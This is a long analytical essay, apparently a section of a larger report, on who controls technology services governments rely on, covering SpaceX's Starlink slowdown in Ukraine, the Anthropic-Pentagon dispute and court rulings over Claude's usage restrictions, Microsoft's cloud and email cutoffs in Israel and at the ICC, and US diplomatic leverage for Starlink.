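Five days later The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk himself had ordered the slowdown, causing "confusion inside the Trump administration" (quoted in Political Wire, *Elon Musk Ordered Ukraine Starlink Slowdown*, 2026). The Journal later reported that Trump had called Musk to ask him to lift the limits. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, suggested that SpaceX could impose limits under its terms of service, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that decisions about access to Starlink were up to SpaceX.

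| Account | Who controlled the speed, if it is true |
|---|---|
| Musk, 15 October: the military or the president decides | The government, with SpaceX following instructions |
| Reuters' sources, 15 October: the order came from inside the White House | Someone in the White House, perhaps without the president's knowledge |
| The Journal, 20 October: Musk ordered it | Musk, even though the Pentagon was paying |
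| Hegseth, 20 October: the terms of service allow it | SpaceX, because the government had agreed to those terms |
| Rubio, 21 October: access is SpaceX's decision | SpaceX, at least for Starlink |
| The Journal's later report: Trump asked Musk to lift the limits | Musk, though the president could try to persuade him |
| SpaceX, November: "There has been no change" | Nobody had used that control, and the slowdown had some other cause |

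Hegseth's account differs importantly from the Journal's. If the Pentagon's contract includes SpaceX's terms of service, and those terms let the company limit speed, SpaceX was using a specific right that the government had given it or had not thought to keep. The government would then have bought a military version of Starlink that still carried one of the risks that made it want one.

Some of these accounts can be true together. Someone in the White House may have asked for a slowdown, and Musk may then have told his engineers to carry it out. Reuters and the Journal would each have reported half of the story, and the government would have got its way through a private request that Musk was free to refuse. Alternatively, Musk may have acted first, and the message to the Pentagon may have only relayed his decision. The reported confusion in Washington and the president's call asking Musk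 to reverse the decision fit this version better. The main evidence against it is a senior Ukrainian official's account that American officials told Ukraine the White House had made the decision.

Musk gave differing explanations for the limits. In late October he admitted that SpaceX had throttled Starlink, and he accused Ukraine of breaking the terms of service by using the civilian system for lethal attacks, a "loophole" he said SpaceX had closed. Ukrainian officials denied the violation. Musk also connected the limits to the risk that Russia would destroy Starlink satellites, according to YAC News. A supplier might decide to limit service for either reason, but a company that was only following orders would need neither.

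He still said the government controlled Starshield, so his complaint about the terms of service applied only to Starlink. But according to the first Ukrainian reports, ordinary Starlink terminals were working normally and the new limit had affected the Starshield package. His explanation therefore doesn't address the service Ukraine was mainly complaining about.

Musk probably gave the order in October. The Journal named him, he has admitted to slowing one of the two services, and SpaceX's staff would have had to make the change in any case. It is much less certain whether somebody in the government asked him to. Trump said he did not believe either he or Musk was responsible, while Vice President JD Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk.

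What happened in November is harder to explain. Zelensky said that SpaceX had denied imposing any restrictions and had blamed a technical problem. Denys Sienik, Ukraine's chargé d'affaires in Washington, also cited a technical problem. SpaceX told Axios that Zelensky's version was false, so Ukraine and SpaceX disagree even about what the company told Ukraine.

A technical fault would not normally begin at the front line and stop over land Ukraine holds. A mistake in SpaceX's area settings could produce that pattern, but Ukraine had recorded the limit in tests on five consecutive days and told the company, so SpaceX had plenty of time to correct a mistake before the end of the month.

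### What Congress has tried to find out

The nine senators, four Republicans and five Democrats, wrote to the Pentagon's inspector general on 15 October. They asked whether any US official had ordered or approved the limits, or known about them in advance. They were also alarmed that American personnel in Ukraine had been unable to reach their bunkers during Russian air raids. Intelligence sharing and early warning had been disrupted around the same time, and the senators acknowledged that the cause was unclear.

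The inspector general, Platte Moring, declined to investigate. He had first suggested sending the senators' questions to the Pentagon's under secretary for policy. That office answered that the disruptions were a contractual matter for the Air Force and the Space Force, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). When the Associated Press asked for comment, the Pentagon referred the question back to the inspector general, and the Air Force did not immediately respond. Moring's spokeswoman said his office might reconsider if new information emerged.

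House members from Silicon Valley wrote to the White House instead. In their letter of 23 October, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published, they argued that either a private contractor had made life-and-death decisions by itself or Trump had directed those decisions. They left out a third possibility, that an official made an informal request and Musk agreed to it. Both sides could then truthfully say that no one had given a formal order.

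On 13 November, Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons, two of the nine senators, wrote to Musk demanding that SpaceX keep everything related to Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine from 1 September onwards, including messages on personal devices and encrypted apps (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Ranking Member Shaheen, Senator Coons Demand Elon Musk Preserve Documents*, 2026). In the full letter, which the committee also published (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2026), they asked for written confirmation by 30 November. They also asked who approved each restriction, under what authority, and whether anyone outside the company directed it.

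Neither a reply from SpaceX nor the contract's terms seem to be public. The senators wrote that they still had "critical unanswered questions" about the terms.

Shaheen and Coons are in the minority, so they cannot issue a subpoena by themselves. But according to Bloomberg's report in Political Wire's *Democrats Ask Musk to Preserve Documents On Starlink* (2026), Democrats gained at least eight Senate seats in the November elections, enough to give them a majority in January. They will then run the committees and can demand the records, if the records still exist.

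Himes wrote on 20 November that his staff had asked SpaceX for a briefing several times without getting a substantive answer. He argued that SpaceX is not entitled to change the service on its own just because the service uses commercial satellites. That contradicts Hegseth, and only the contract can show which of them is right. Himes understood that SpaceX had restored only some of the service, and he also asked exactly which parts of Ukraine were receiving Starshield.

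In his letter, Himes also threatened the funding for separate satellite systems that SpaceX is developing for the US government to own. He wrote that he would find it difficult to keep supporting that funding until he got answers. Losing it would cost SpaceX money, but it would also delay the systems that could give the government more control.

### Why unclear responsibility is useful

Ukrainian officials called the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon on 14 and 15 October to find out what had happened. They heard it was a White House decision. Within a week Rubio said it was up to SpaceX, and in November SpaceX said nothing had changed. When the BBC asked Zelensky on 26 November who was responsible, he said, "Technically SpaceX, politically, I don't know, I really don't know."

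A government in this position cannot tell whom to bargain with or whom to punish. SpaceX can refer the government's complaints to the president, who can say that he gave no order. This makes it easier for both to do things they would not want to defend in public. The administration can put pressure on a friendly country without admitting that it weakened that country's air defences, and Musk can stop a use of his network without admitting that he overruled his biggest military customer. Musk also co-leads Project Meridian, the Pentagon's study of future weapons, which makes it even harder to tell whether he is acting as a supplier or for the US government.

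None of this requires a plan, because officials who do not know who made the decision protect the decision-maker as well as officials who lie about it.

Deniability makes it harder to extract a concession, though. On 9 October, at a meeting in Miami, Trump's envoys told Ukrainian officials that Washington was frustrated with their strikes on Russian oil refineries, which Trump blamed for high fuel prices before the midterm elections. The limits began within days. Katola reported that senior Ukrainian officials had told the Financial Times they saw the cap as pressure during the peace talks. But if the limits were meant as a threat over the refineries, nobody could say so openly or promise to lift them in return for a halt to the strikes. Ukraine resumed its strikes on 15 October.

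The confusion may also hurt SpaceX, because customers can assume the worst about both the company and its government. The Silicon Valley members warned that foreign buyers would conclude American technology is unreliable or open to arbitrary government interference.

A few records would settle most of the dispute:

- The contract and its task orders would show whether the Pentagon had bought unlimited speed, whether SpaceX's terms of service applied, and who could change the service without notice.
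- SpaceX's configuration logs would show who changed the settings, when, and for which terminals and areas. They could also clear up a problem with the dates. YAC News places Musk's order on 14 October, but Ukrainian units were already losing connections the night before.
- The message that Reuters' sources described would show whether the White House was giving an order, making a request or passing on news of something SpaceX had already done.
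- Records of the calls between Trump and Musk, and of how SpaceX restored the service on 24 October, would show whether the president gave an instruction or asked a favour.

The contract matters most. If it promised Ukraine unlimited speed and Musk acted alone, SpaceX broke it, and the government has a legal remedy, even if it came too late for the interceptor crews. If the contract did not mention speed, SpaceX had the right to decide it all along, so the president of the United States had to ask the company.

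## Conditions of use: AI developers that limit what a government may do

SpaceX could slow Ukraine's drones because it runs the network they use. An AI developer may have much less control over its product, because a customer can run a copy of a model on its own computers. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about how much control the company still had over Claude once the military had it.

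### Three ways to restrict a model

A developer can set rules in a contract or in its usage policy, which lists what customers may and may not do with its service. It can train the model to refuse certain requests. It can also withhold the model by cutting off access or declining to supply newer versions.

The most detailed public evidence on how these methods work inside a military comes from Judge Rita Lin's August 2026 ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California). The military uses Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. Anthropic's safeguards on the commercial version can detect harmful activity and sometimes step in, but on Claude Gov they only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic also cannot read the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery.

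Most of this comes from sworn statements by Anthropic's own executives. Lin called it undisputed, meaning only that the government offered no evidence against it, not that anyone had inspected the systems for her. Still, the government had good reason to challenge it, and its lawyers instead told her that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

| Restriction | On a service the developer runs | On the Pentagon's classified systems |
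|---|---|---|
| Contract terms and usage policy | The developer can look for violations and suspend the customer | Still binding, but the developer cannot see violations |
| Training the model to refuse | Works | Works in the delivered copy until the customer replaces it |
| Cutting off access | Works at once | Does not work |
| Withholding new versions | Works | Works slowly, as the old version falls behind |

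A contract term is hard to enforce when the customer holds all the evidence of a breach and that evidence is secret. Anthropic would probably learn of a violation only from a leak, a contractor or the government itself.

Trained refusals are the only restriction that operates inside a classified network without anyone's cooperation, but they are imprecise. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude and found that it refused some prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix this. A model may also fail to refuse the uses its developer most wants to prevent. If an analyst asks it to sort a list of phone numbers, for example, the model may be unable to determine whether the numbers belong to Americans.

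To change a delivered model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, because it cannot update the model as a software company would. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test the replacement before the Pentagon decides whether to install it. Residual control is therefore split between the Pentagon, which decides what happens to the copy it has, and Anthropic, which decides how the next one will behave.

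### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Several developers supplied models for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. According to DefenseScoop (2026), Claude was the only model from the original partners that the military also used in classified work. The military got access to Claude for that work through Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defence contracts.

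The usage policy for the military was already looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

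Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A better model could remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but it would strengthen the legal argument against surveillance, because it could do more with the data that agencies may already lawfully collect. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its values.

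Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors and none of them would ever have a veto over it.

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that terms stricter than the law gave Anthropic an "operational veto", and that the company might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation if it thought someone had violated one of its restrictions. He later said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Lin treated this as an offer to relax a ban, but a commander could reasonably see it as having to ask a company for permission during a fight.

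Another complaint in the memo was that Anthropic had questioned how the military was using Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports in the court record that the company had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

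The Pentagon's fear of a remote shutdown turned out to be unfounded, but part of its case doesn't depend on that fear. "Mass surveillance" has no exact boundary, so an officer who is unsure where the contract draws it may hold back from lawful work. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supports the administration's position, stresses this kind of uncertainty. Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the Pentagon's business, but he objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of something the military relies on.

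### The order of 27 February

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The designation is a finding that a supplier endangers military systems, and it can bar the supplier from defence work. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

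Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported that he also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. That ban would have applied even to a contractor that used Claude only to write its advertising.

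Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of its designation the same day.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed that deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater", though he was describing a rival that had just replaced his company. Live in the Future, a little-known website, reports that OpenAI signed first and then offered restrictions much like Anthropic's as voluntary concessions. If so, the Pentagon cared less about the wording of the restrictions than about who could enforce them. A developer that accepts every lawful use can still train its model to refuse some uses, but it has given up the right to complain when the customer gets around the refusals.

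In May the Pentagon announced classified-work agreements with more of Anthropic's rivals. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) names SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, along with Google, whose deal had become public earlier that week. The full terms are not public. Hegseth's January order implies that all of these companies accepted the "any lawful use" clause, and Live in the Future found no sign that SpaceX or Nvidia had disclosed any limits of their own. The Pentagon was reducing its dependence on Anthropic partly by buying more from SpaceX, which already ran its satellite links.

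### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, a military procurement law known as section 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, the sole power to review decisions under the 2018 act. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in Lin's court in California.

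Lin acted first, issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and officials could still move to other suppliers by ordinary lawful means.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the order. ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) The three judges were deciding only whether to pause the designation, and they weighed the harm to each side. They wrote that Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", a phrase the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* also quotes,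 while a pause would have had judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war. The court agreed to hear the case quickly.

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and misused section 3252. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic lost on one main point, its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

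A week later, on 3 September, Michael wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). His statement was correct, even though it sounded like defiance, because Judge Lin had no power over the designation under the 2018 law.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

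| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | The 2018 supply-chain act |
| Whose conduct can create a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a system |
| Government actions under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings and the section 3252 designation | The designation under the 2018 act |
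| Outcome | Anthropic won on almost every claim | The government won |

The definitions explain much of the difference. A company that openly insists on a contract term is hardly an adversary subverting a system. But *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the D.C. Circuit's majority read "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control something skilfully. On that reading, motive is irrelevant. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", and said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

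This also explains why Lin's best evidence counted for so little in Washington. Michael's friendly email and the threat to use the Defense Production Act suggest that officials never really feared sabotage, but the majority's test doesn't require them to. Anthropic meets the test because it can shape how Claude behaves and is willing to make Claude decline some tasks.

But the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She pointed to Hegseth's complaint about the company's "arrogance" and to Michael's statement that the risk grew as Anthropic became more hostile in the press. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term. Both motives were probably present. Anthropic's refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude,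 but it does not explain Hegseth's attempt, which only Lin had to consider, to stop a contractor from using Claude for unrelated work.

Lin and the D.C. Circuit also drew different conclusions from the way Anthropic replaces its models. Lin reasoned that a delivered model does not change, and that the Pentagon can test each new version before deciding whether to install it. The D.C. Circuit answered that the military cannot stay with AI systems "trapped in amber" and will need new versions, each of which gives Anthropic another chance to train in behaviour that the Pentagon does not want. The majority has a point, because the right to reject an upgrade is worth little to a military that needs it. But every AI developer shapes its models through training, so the Pentagon would face this risk with any supplier, and Anthropic differed from the others in having refused the clause.

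Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that because "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and malicious acts, it should cover only deceptive conduct of that kind. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk becoming a national security threat. SpaceX's speed limits on Starshield would arguably fit the majority's definition at least as well as a rule in Anthropic's usage policy, but the Pentagon would find it much harder to exclude SpaceX.

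On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. Morse predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

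For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies, and contractors may still use Claude for work unrelated to the military.

### What a supplier can see

A supplier that still runs the service can do more to enforce its terms, as Microsoft did in Israel. In August 2025 the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of a huge number of phone calls by Palestinians on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit the mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

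Microsoft learned of this from the Guardian's reporting. It had reviewed its work for the Israeli military that spring, and said in May that it had found no evidence that Israel had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. For the second review, it examined its own business records because its privacy commitments kept it from reading the customer's files. Those records supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the use of storage in the Netherlands. The journalists had sources that Microsoft lacked, and Smith thanked them for their reporting.

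By then, seven weeks had passed since the first article. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data off Microsoft's servers within days of that article, apparently to another American company's cloud. Microsoft could cut off the unit's access to its servers, but the surveillance probably continued.

Microsoft could check its invoices and turn off services, but Anthropic can do neither on a classified network, so it has to ask how its models are used. When one of its executives asked, or seemed to ask, the Pentagon cited the question as a reason to distrust the company. This gives other developers a reason not to ask. If nobody checks compliance, a usage policy restrains only customers who are willing to follow it.

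### Who had leverage

The Pentagon had less leverage as a customer than its budget suggests. Its agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had kept rising, although the injunction was in force by then. Even if Anthropic's estimate is several times too high, the company stood to lose far more from government punishment than from losing the contract.

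Much of that power came from the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, which the government later admitted it had no statutory authority to impose. The ban still had an effect before Lin blocked it. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. A government can therefore gain some leverage from an unlawful order until a court stops it.

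The Pentagon depended on Anthropic's model, Claude. Michael predicted in March that dropping it would cause little disruption, according to MeriTalk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September he was calling it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". About 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude by then, slightly behind the Pentagon's 180-day deadline. Installing a different model takes minutes, but retraining users takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

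But Anthropic could not take back the copies of Claude that the Pentagon already had. If it had stopped cooperating on 27 February, those copies would have kept running while the Pentagon looked for replacements. The company never threatened to stop cooperating, and it repeatedly offered to help with a handover. Trump still warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful, so he may have overestimated what the company could do.

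Anthropic was in a stronger position with models it had not yet delivered. On 7 April it announced a programme to use its new model, Mythos, to defend computer networks. Ten days later Amodei discussed collaborating on it with senior White House officials. News reports cited in Lin's ruling indicated that the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, and the space agency NASA had begun to deploy it. Lin took this as evidence that the government did not believe its own warnings about the company. It may also mean that officials wanted different things, since network defence has little to do with the two uses in dispute. Less than two months after the president had written, "We don't need it, we don't want it", parts of the government were seeking Anthropic's newest work.

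Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost its Pentagon business, while the Pentagon failed to get Claude on the terms it wanted and bought other models instead. As rivals replace Claude on military systems, Anthropic's usage policy restricts less and less of what the military does. The policy might have restricted the military more if other developers had insisted on the same limits. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google. They signed it in a personal capacity, however, and both companies made deals with the Pentagon.

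## When the company acts for its home government

American technology companies rarely fight their own government in public and in court, as Anthropic did. Much of the power that Musk or Microsoft seems to have over foreigners may therefore be the power of the United States, exercised through its companies, as Farrell and Newman's theory of chokepoints would suggest.

If this explained everything, it would hardly matter who controlled SpaceX. A foreign ministry would be just as exposed to any other American supplier, and replacing Musk with a more predictable owner would not make the ministry any safer.

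### Whose wish prevails

The two explanations predict different results only when a company and its home government disagree. If the government makes the company drop a customer it wanted to keep, the state holds the power. If the company drops a customer the government wanted it to serve, and the government fails to stop it, the company holds the power.

Governments also sometimes leave a decision to a company they could have overruled. Musk said he would have obeyed a presidential order to extend Starlink to Crimea in 2022, but President Joe Biden didn't give one. If Musk meant it, the decision was his only because Biden did not overrule him.

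A company's freedom to refuse also depends on how the government makes its request. Defying a sanctions order can be a crime. If the White House asks by phone, the company can refuse, though it may worry about its contracts afterwards.

### The prosecutor's email

On 6 February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities. A few months earlier the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In May, Quell (2025) reported in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* that, according to court staff, Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, and that he had moved to a Swiss provider.

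Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft (2025) said it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". Microsoft therefore acknowledged that Khan had lost his account, but did not say who had disconnected him.

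Microsoft's later accounts did not settle the question. In June, Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported that Microsoft said it had consulted the court about the suspension and had since changed its policies. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, the company also apologised to a committee of the British Parliament for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the episode, but it maintains that the court made the decisions about access.

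The sanctions are the obvious reason the account was closed, whoever closed it. They forbid American companies to provide services to the people they name, and violators can face 20 years in prison or a $1 million fine, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article on the website Justice Info. Nicolas Guillou, a judge at the court who is also under sanctions, said Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts. DW reported that he also could not book European hotels through Booking.com, because its parent company is American. These companies have different owners and sell different things, so their owners' opinions of the court are unlikely to explain why they all did the same.

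The companies have some discretion because the sanctions are broadly worded. A nervous supplier may cut off more than the law requires, and the Dutch government has been talking to the court's suppliers to prevent this. Court staff backed up evidence in case Microsoft had to stop serving the court altogether. The sanctions described in the Justice Info article cover 11 individuals, but Trump has also considered sanctioning the whole court, which Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, said would "bring things to a halt".

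On 31 October 2025 the court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company the German government owns. The change covers about 1,800 workstations, according to Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform*. Another American supplier would have been bound by the same sanctions. But the court still works with Microsoft in other ways, and its prosecutors have been using evidence systems from companies in Chicago and Boston, so the switch removes only part of the US government's leverage.

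### Requests to switch Starlink on or off

In October 2026 Reuters reported, citing six former senior US officials, that the Biden and Trump administrations had both repeatedly asked SpaceX to turn Starlink on or off in other countries. The Straits Times also ran the story as *US has for years asked Musk to alter Starlink service in Ukraine* (2026).

Biden's aides gave SpaceX intelligence that two armed groups allied with Iran, the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon, were using Starlink terminals obtained through middlemen. The aides asked the company to find and disable the terminals, and two of them said it had shut down at least some. The Biden administration also wanted Starlink service inside Iran. The Trump administration asked for it after the US-Israeli strikes of June 2025 and February 2026, hoping to help anti-government protesters communicate.

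Raw Story's *Bombshell report guts Marco Rubio’s claim White House ‘cannot direct’ Musk* (2026) treats this as a refutation of the secretary of state, who had said two days earlier that "we cannot direct a private company". The officials described requests, which a company can refuse, so their account doesn't quite refute him. But Rubio's statement was too broad, because his government had directed a series of private companies to stop serving Khan.

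The requests about Yemen, Lebanon and Iran are little evidence of who would win a disagreement. SpaceX had no obvious reason to want Hezbollah as a customer, for example. Ukraine in 2022 is better evidence, because Biden's team pressed SpaceX to widen the Ukrainian military's use of Starlink after the invasion. If Reuters' earlier report about Kherson is correct, Musk cut coverage there during an offensive, against the general direction of US policy. It is unclear from the officials' account whether anyone in Washington objected to that order, and some of those officials shared Musk's fear of nuclear escalation.

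Ukraine has since had to deal with both Musk and President Trump. In August 2026 it wanted to use Starlink to guide drones inside Russia, and it hoped Musk would agree if it limited the depth of the strikes. The Irish Times' *Ukraine seeks Musk’s go-ahead to use Starlink-equipped drones inside Russia* (2026) reports that Trump was non-committal when the plan came up in the Oval Office. People at the meeting expected Musk to refuse. Trump's support might have changed Musk's mind, but Trump did not seem to want the strikes either.

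### Starlink in the minerals talks

In February 2025 the United States was pressing Ukraine for a share of its mineral wealth. After Zelensky rejected a first proposal, American negotiators raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine off from Starlink, three sources told Shalal and Roulette for *US could cut Ukraine’s access to Starlink internet services over minerals*. One of the sources, who had been briefed on the talks, said the subject came up again when Trump's envoy Keith Kellogg met Zelensky on 20 February, and that the Ukrainians were told a shutoff was imminent unless they reached a deal.

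The Kyiv Independent's *US threatens to shut off Starlink if Ukraine won't sign minerals deal* notes that Musk denied on 22 February that the United States had made such a threat. He was in a position to know SpaceX's plans, but nothing in the Reuters account indicates that he attended the meetings. His denial is therefore better evidence that he had not agreed to a shutoff than that nobody had mentioned one.

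The negotiators would have needed his help to carry out the threat. The Pentagon could stop paying for its part of the service, but Poland also pays tens of millions of dollars a year on Ukraine's behalf, according to the Newsweek opinion piece *Tech bros already control us, now they want to control our wars* (2026). To disconnect the terminals Poland was paying for, SpaceX would have had to refuse Poland's money, either willingly or under some legal order.

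Musk was working for Trump at the time, so Ukraine could not count on him to refuse. If the report is accurate, the US government gained leverage from a service it did not own or operate, because Ukraine believed Musk might cooperate. SpaceX had nothing to gain from the minerals and risked looking unreliable to other customers.

### Tariffs and Starlink licences

American diplomats have also used their government's leverage to help SpaceX. *US pushes nations facing tariffs to approve Musk's Starlink, Washington Post reports* (Ward, 2025) describes State Department cables about embassies pressing countries to clear obstacles for satellite companies, often mentioning Starlink by name. The cables did not show the administration demanding favours for Starlink in exchange for lower tariffs.

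Lesotho, a small country in southern Africa, licensed Starlink two weeks after Trump announced a 50% tariff on its goods. A State Department memo said Lesotho's government "hopes that licensing Starlink demonstrates goodwill", according to a letter in which House Oversight Democrats (2025) asked for an investigation. This is the kind of anticipation that Hacker and Pierson describe. Washington may not have needed to make a threat, because Lesotho could guess what would please it.

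The pressure on Gambia was more direct. ProPublica reported that the US ambassador, Sharon Cromer, visited the communications minister, Lamin Jabbi, in February 2025 while he was reviewing Starlink's application. She listed American aid to Gambia and noted that key projects were under review, including a $25 million one to improve the electricity system. Jabbi's deputy took this as a veiled threat. On 19 March, Jabbi met Starlink's representatives in Washington, but they did not reach an agreement. The same day, Cromer wrote to Gambia's president, urging him to help the company get its approvals. Jabbi still had not given in when ProPublica published its investigation.

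Gambia needed American aid and did not yet need Starlink, so all of this leverage belonged to the US government, which had its own reasons to use it. The State Department said it wanted an American company to succeed over "compromised Chinese competitors", and Cromer had begun helping Starlink under Biden. The White House said Musk had nothing to do with deals involving Starlink. But he was a major donor with a White House post, and ten current and former State Department officials told ProPublica that the campaign was an alarming departure from normal practice.

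### The threat to retire Dragon

Musk left the administration at the end of May 2025 and soon attacked Trump's tax and spending bill. On 5 June Trump suggested cancelling the government contracts and subsidies of Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would "begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately". Dragon was the only American vehicle that could carry astronauts to and from the International Space Station, as Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter to Rubio (Warren 2025).

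Musk withdrew the threat within hours. Carrying it out would have endangered a NASA contract worth about $5 billion and might have provoked a much harsher response. Warren's letter mentions calls to nationalise SpaceX or seize control of it under the Defense Production Act. It also mentions a law that lets the government use a company's patents without a licence.

Trump's threat lasted longer. The White House told the Pentagon and NASA to collect information on SpaceX's contracts so that it could retaliate, according to a Reuters report in Fox Business' *White House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam*. On 9 June an official at the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, asked agencies for a "scorecard" giving each contract's value and whether any competitor could do the work. The question about competitors is close to Emerson's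 definition of dependence.

Officials concluded that most of the contracts were too important to the Pentagon and NASA to end, according to a Wall Street Journal report that July, summarised in *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025). The agencies that supplied the answers were SpaceX customers and may have overstated how much they needed the company. Even so, a president who was furious with Musk left most of the contracts alone after the review.

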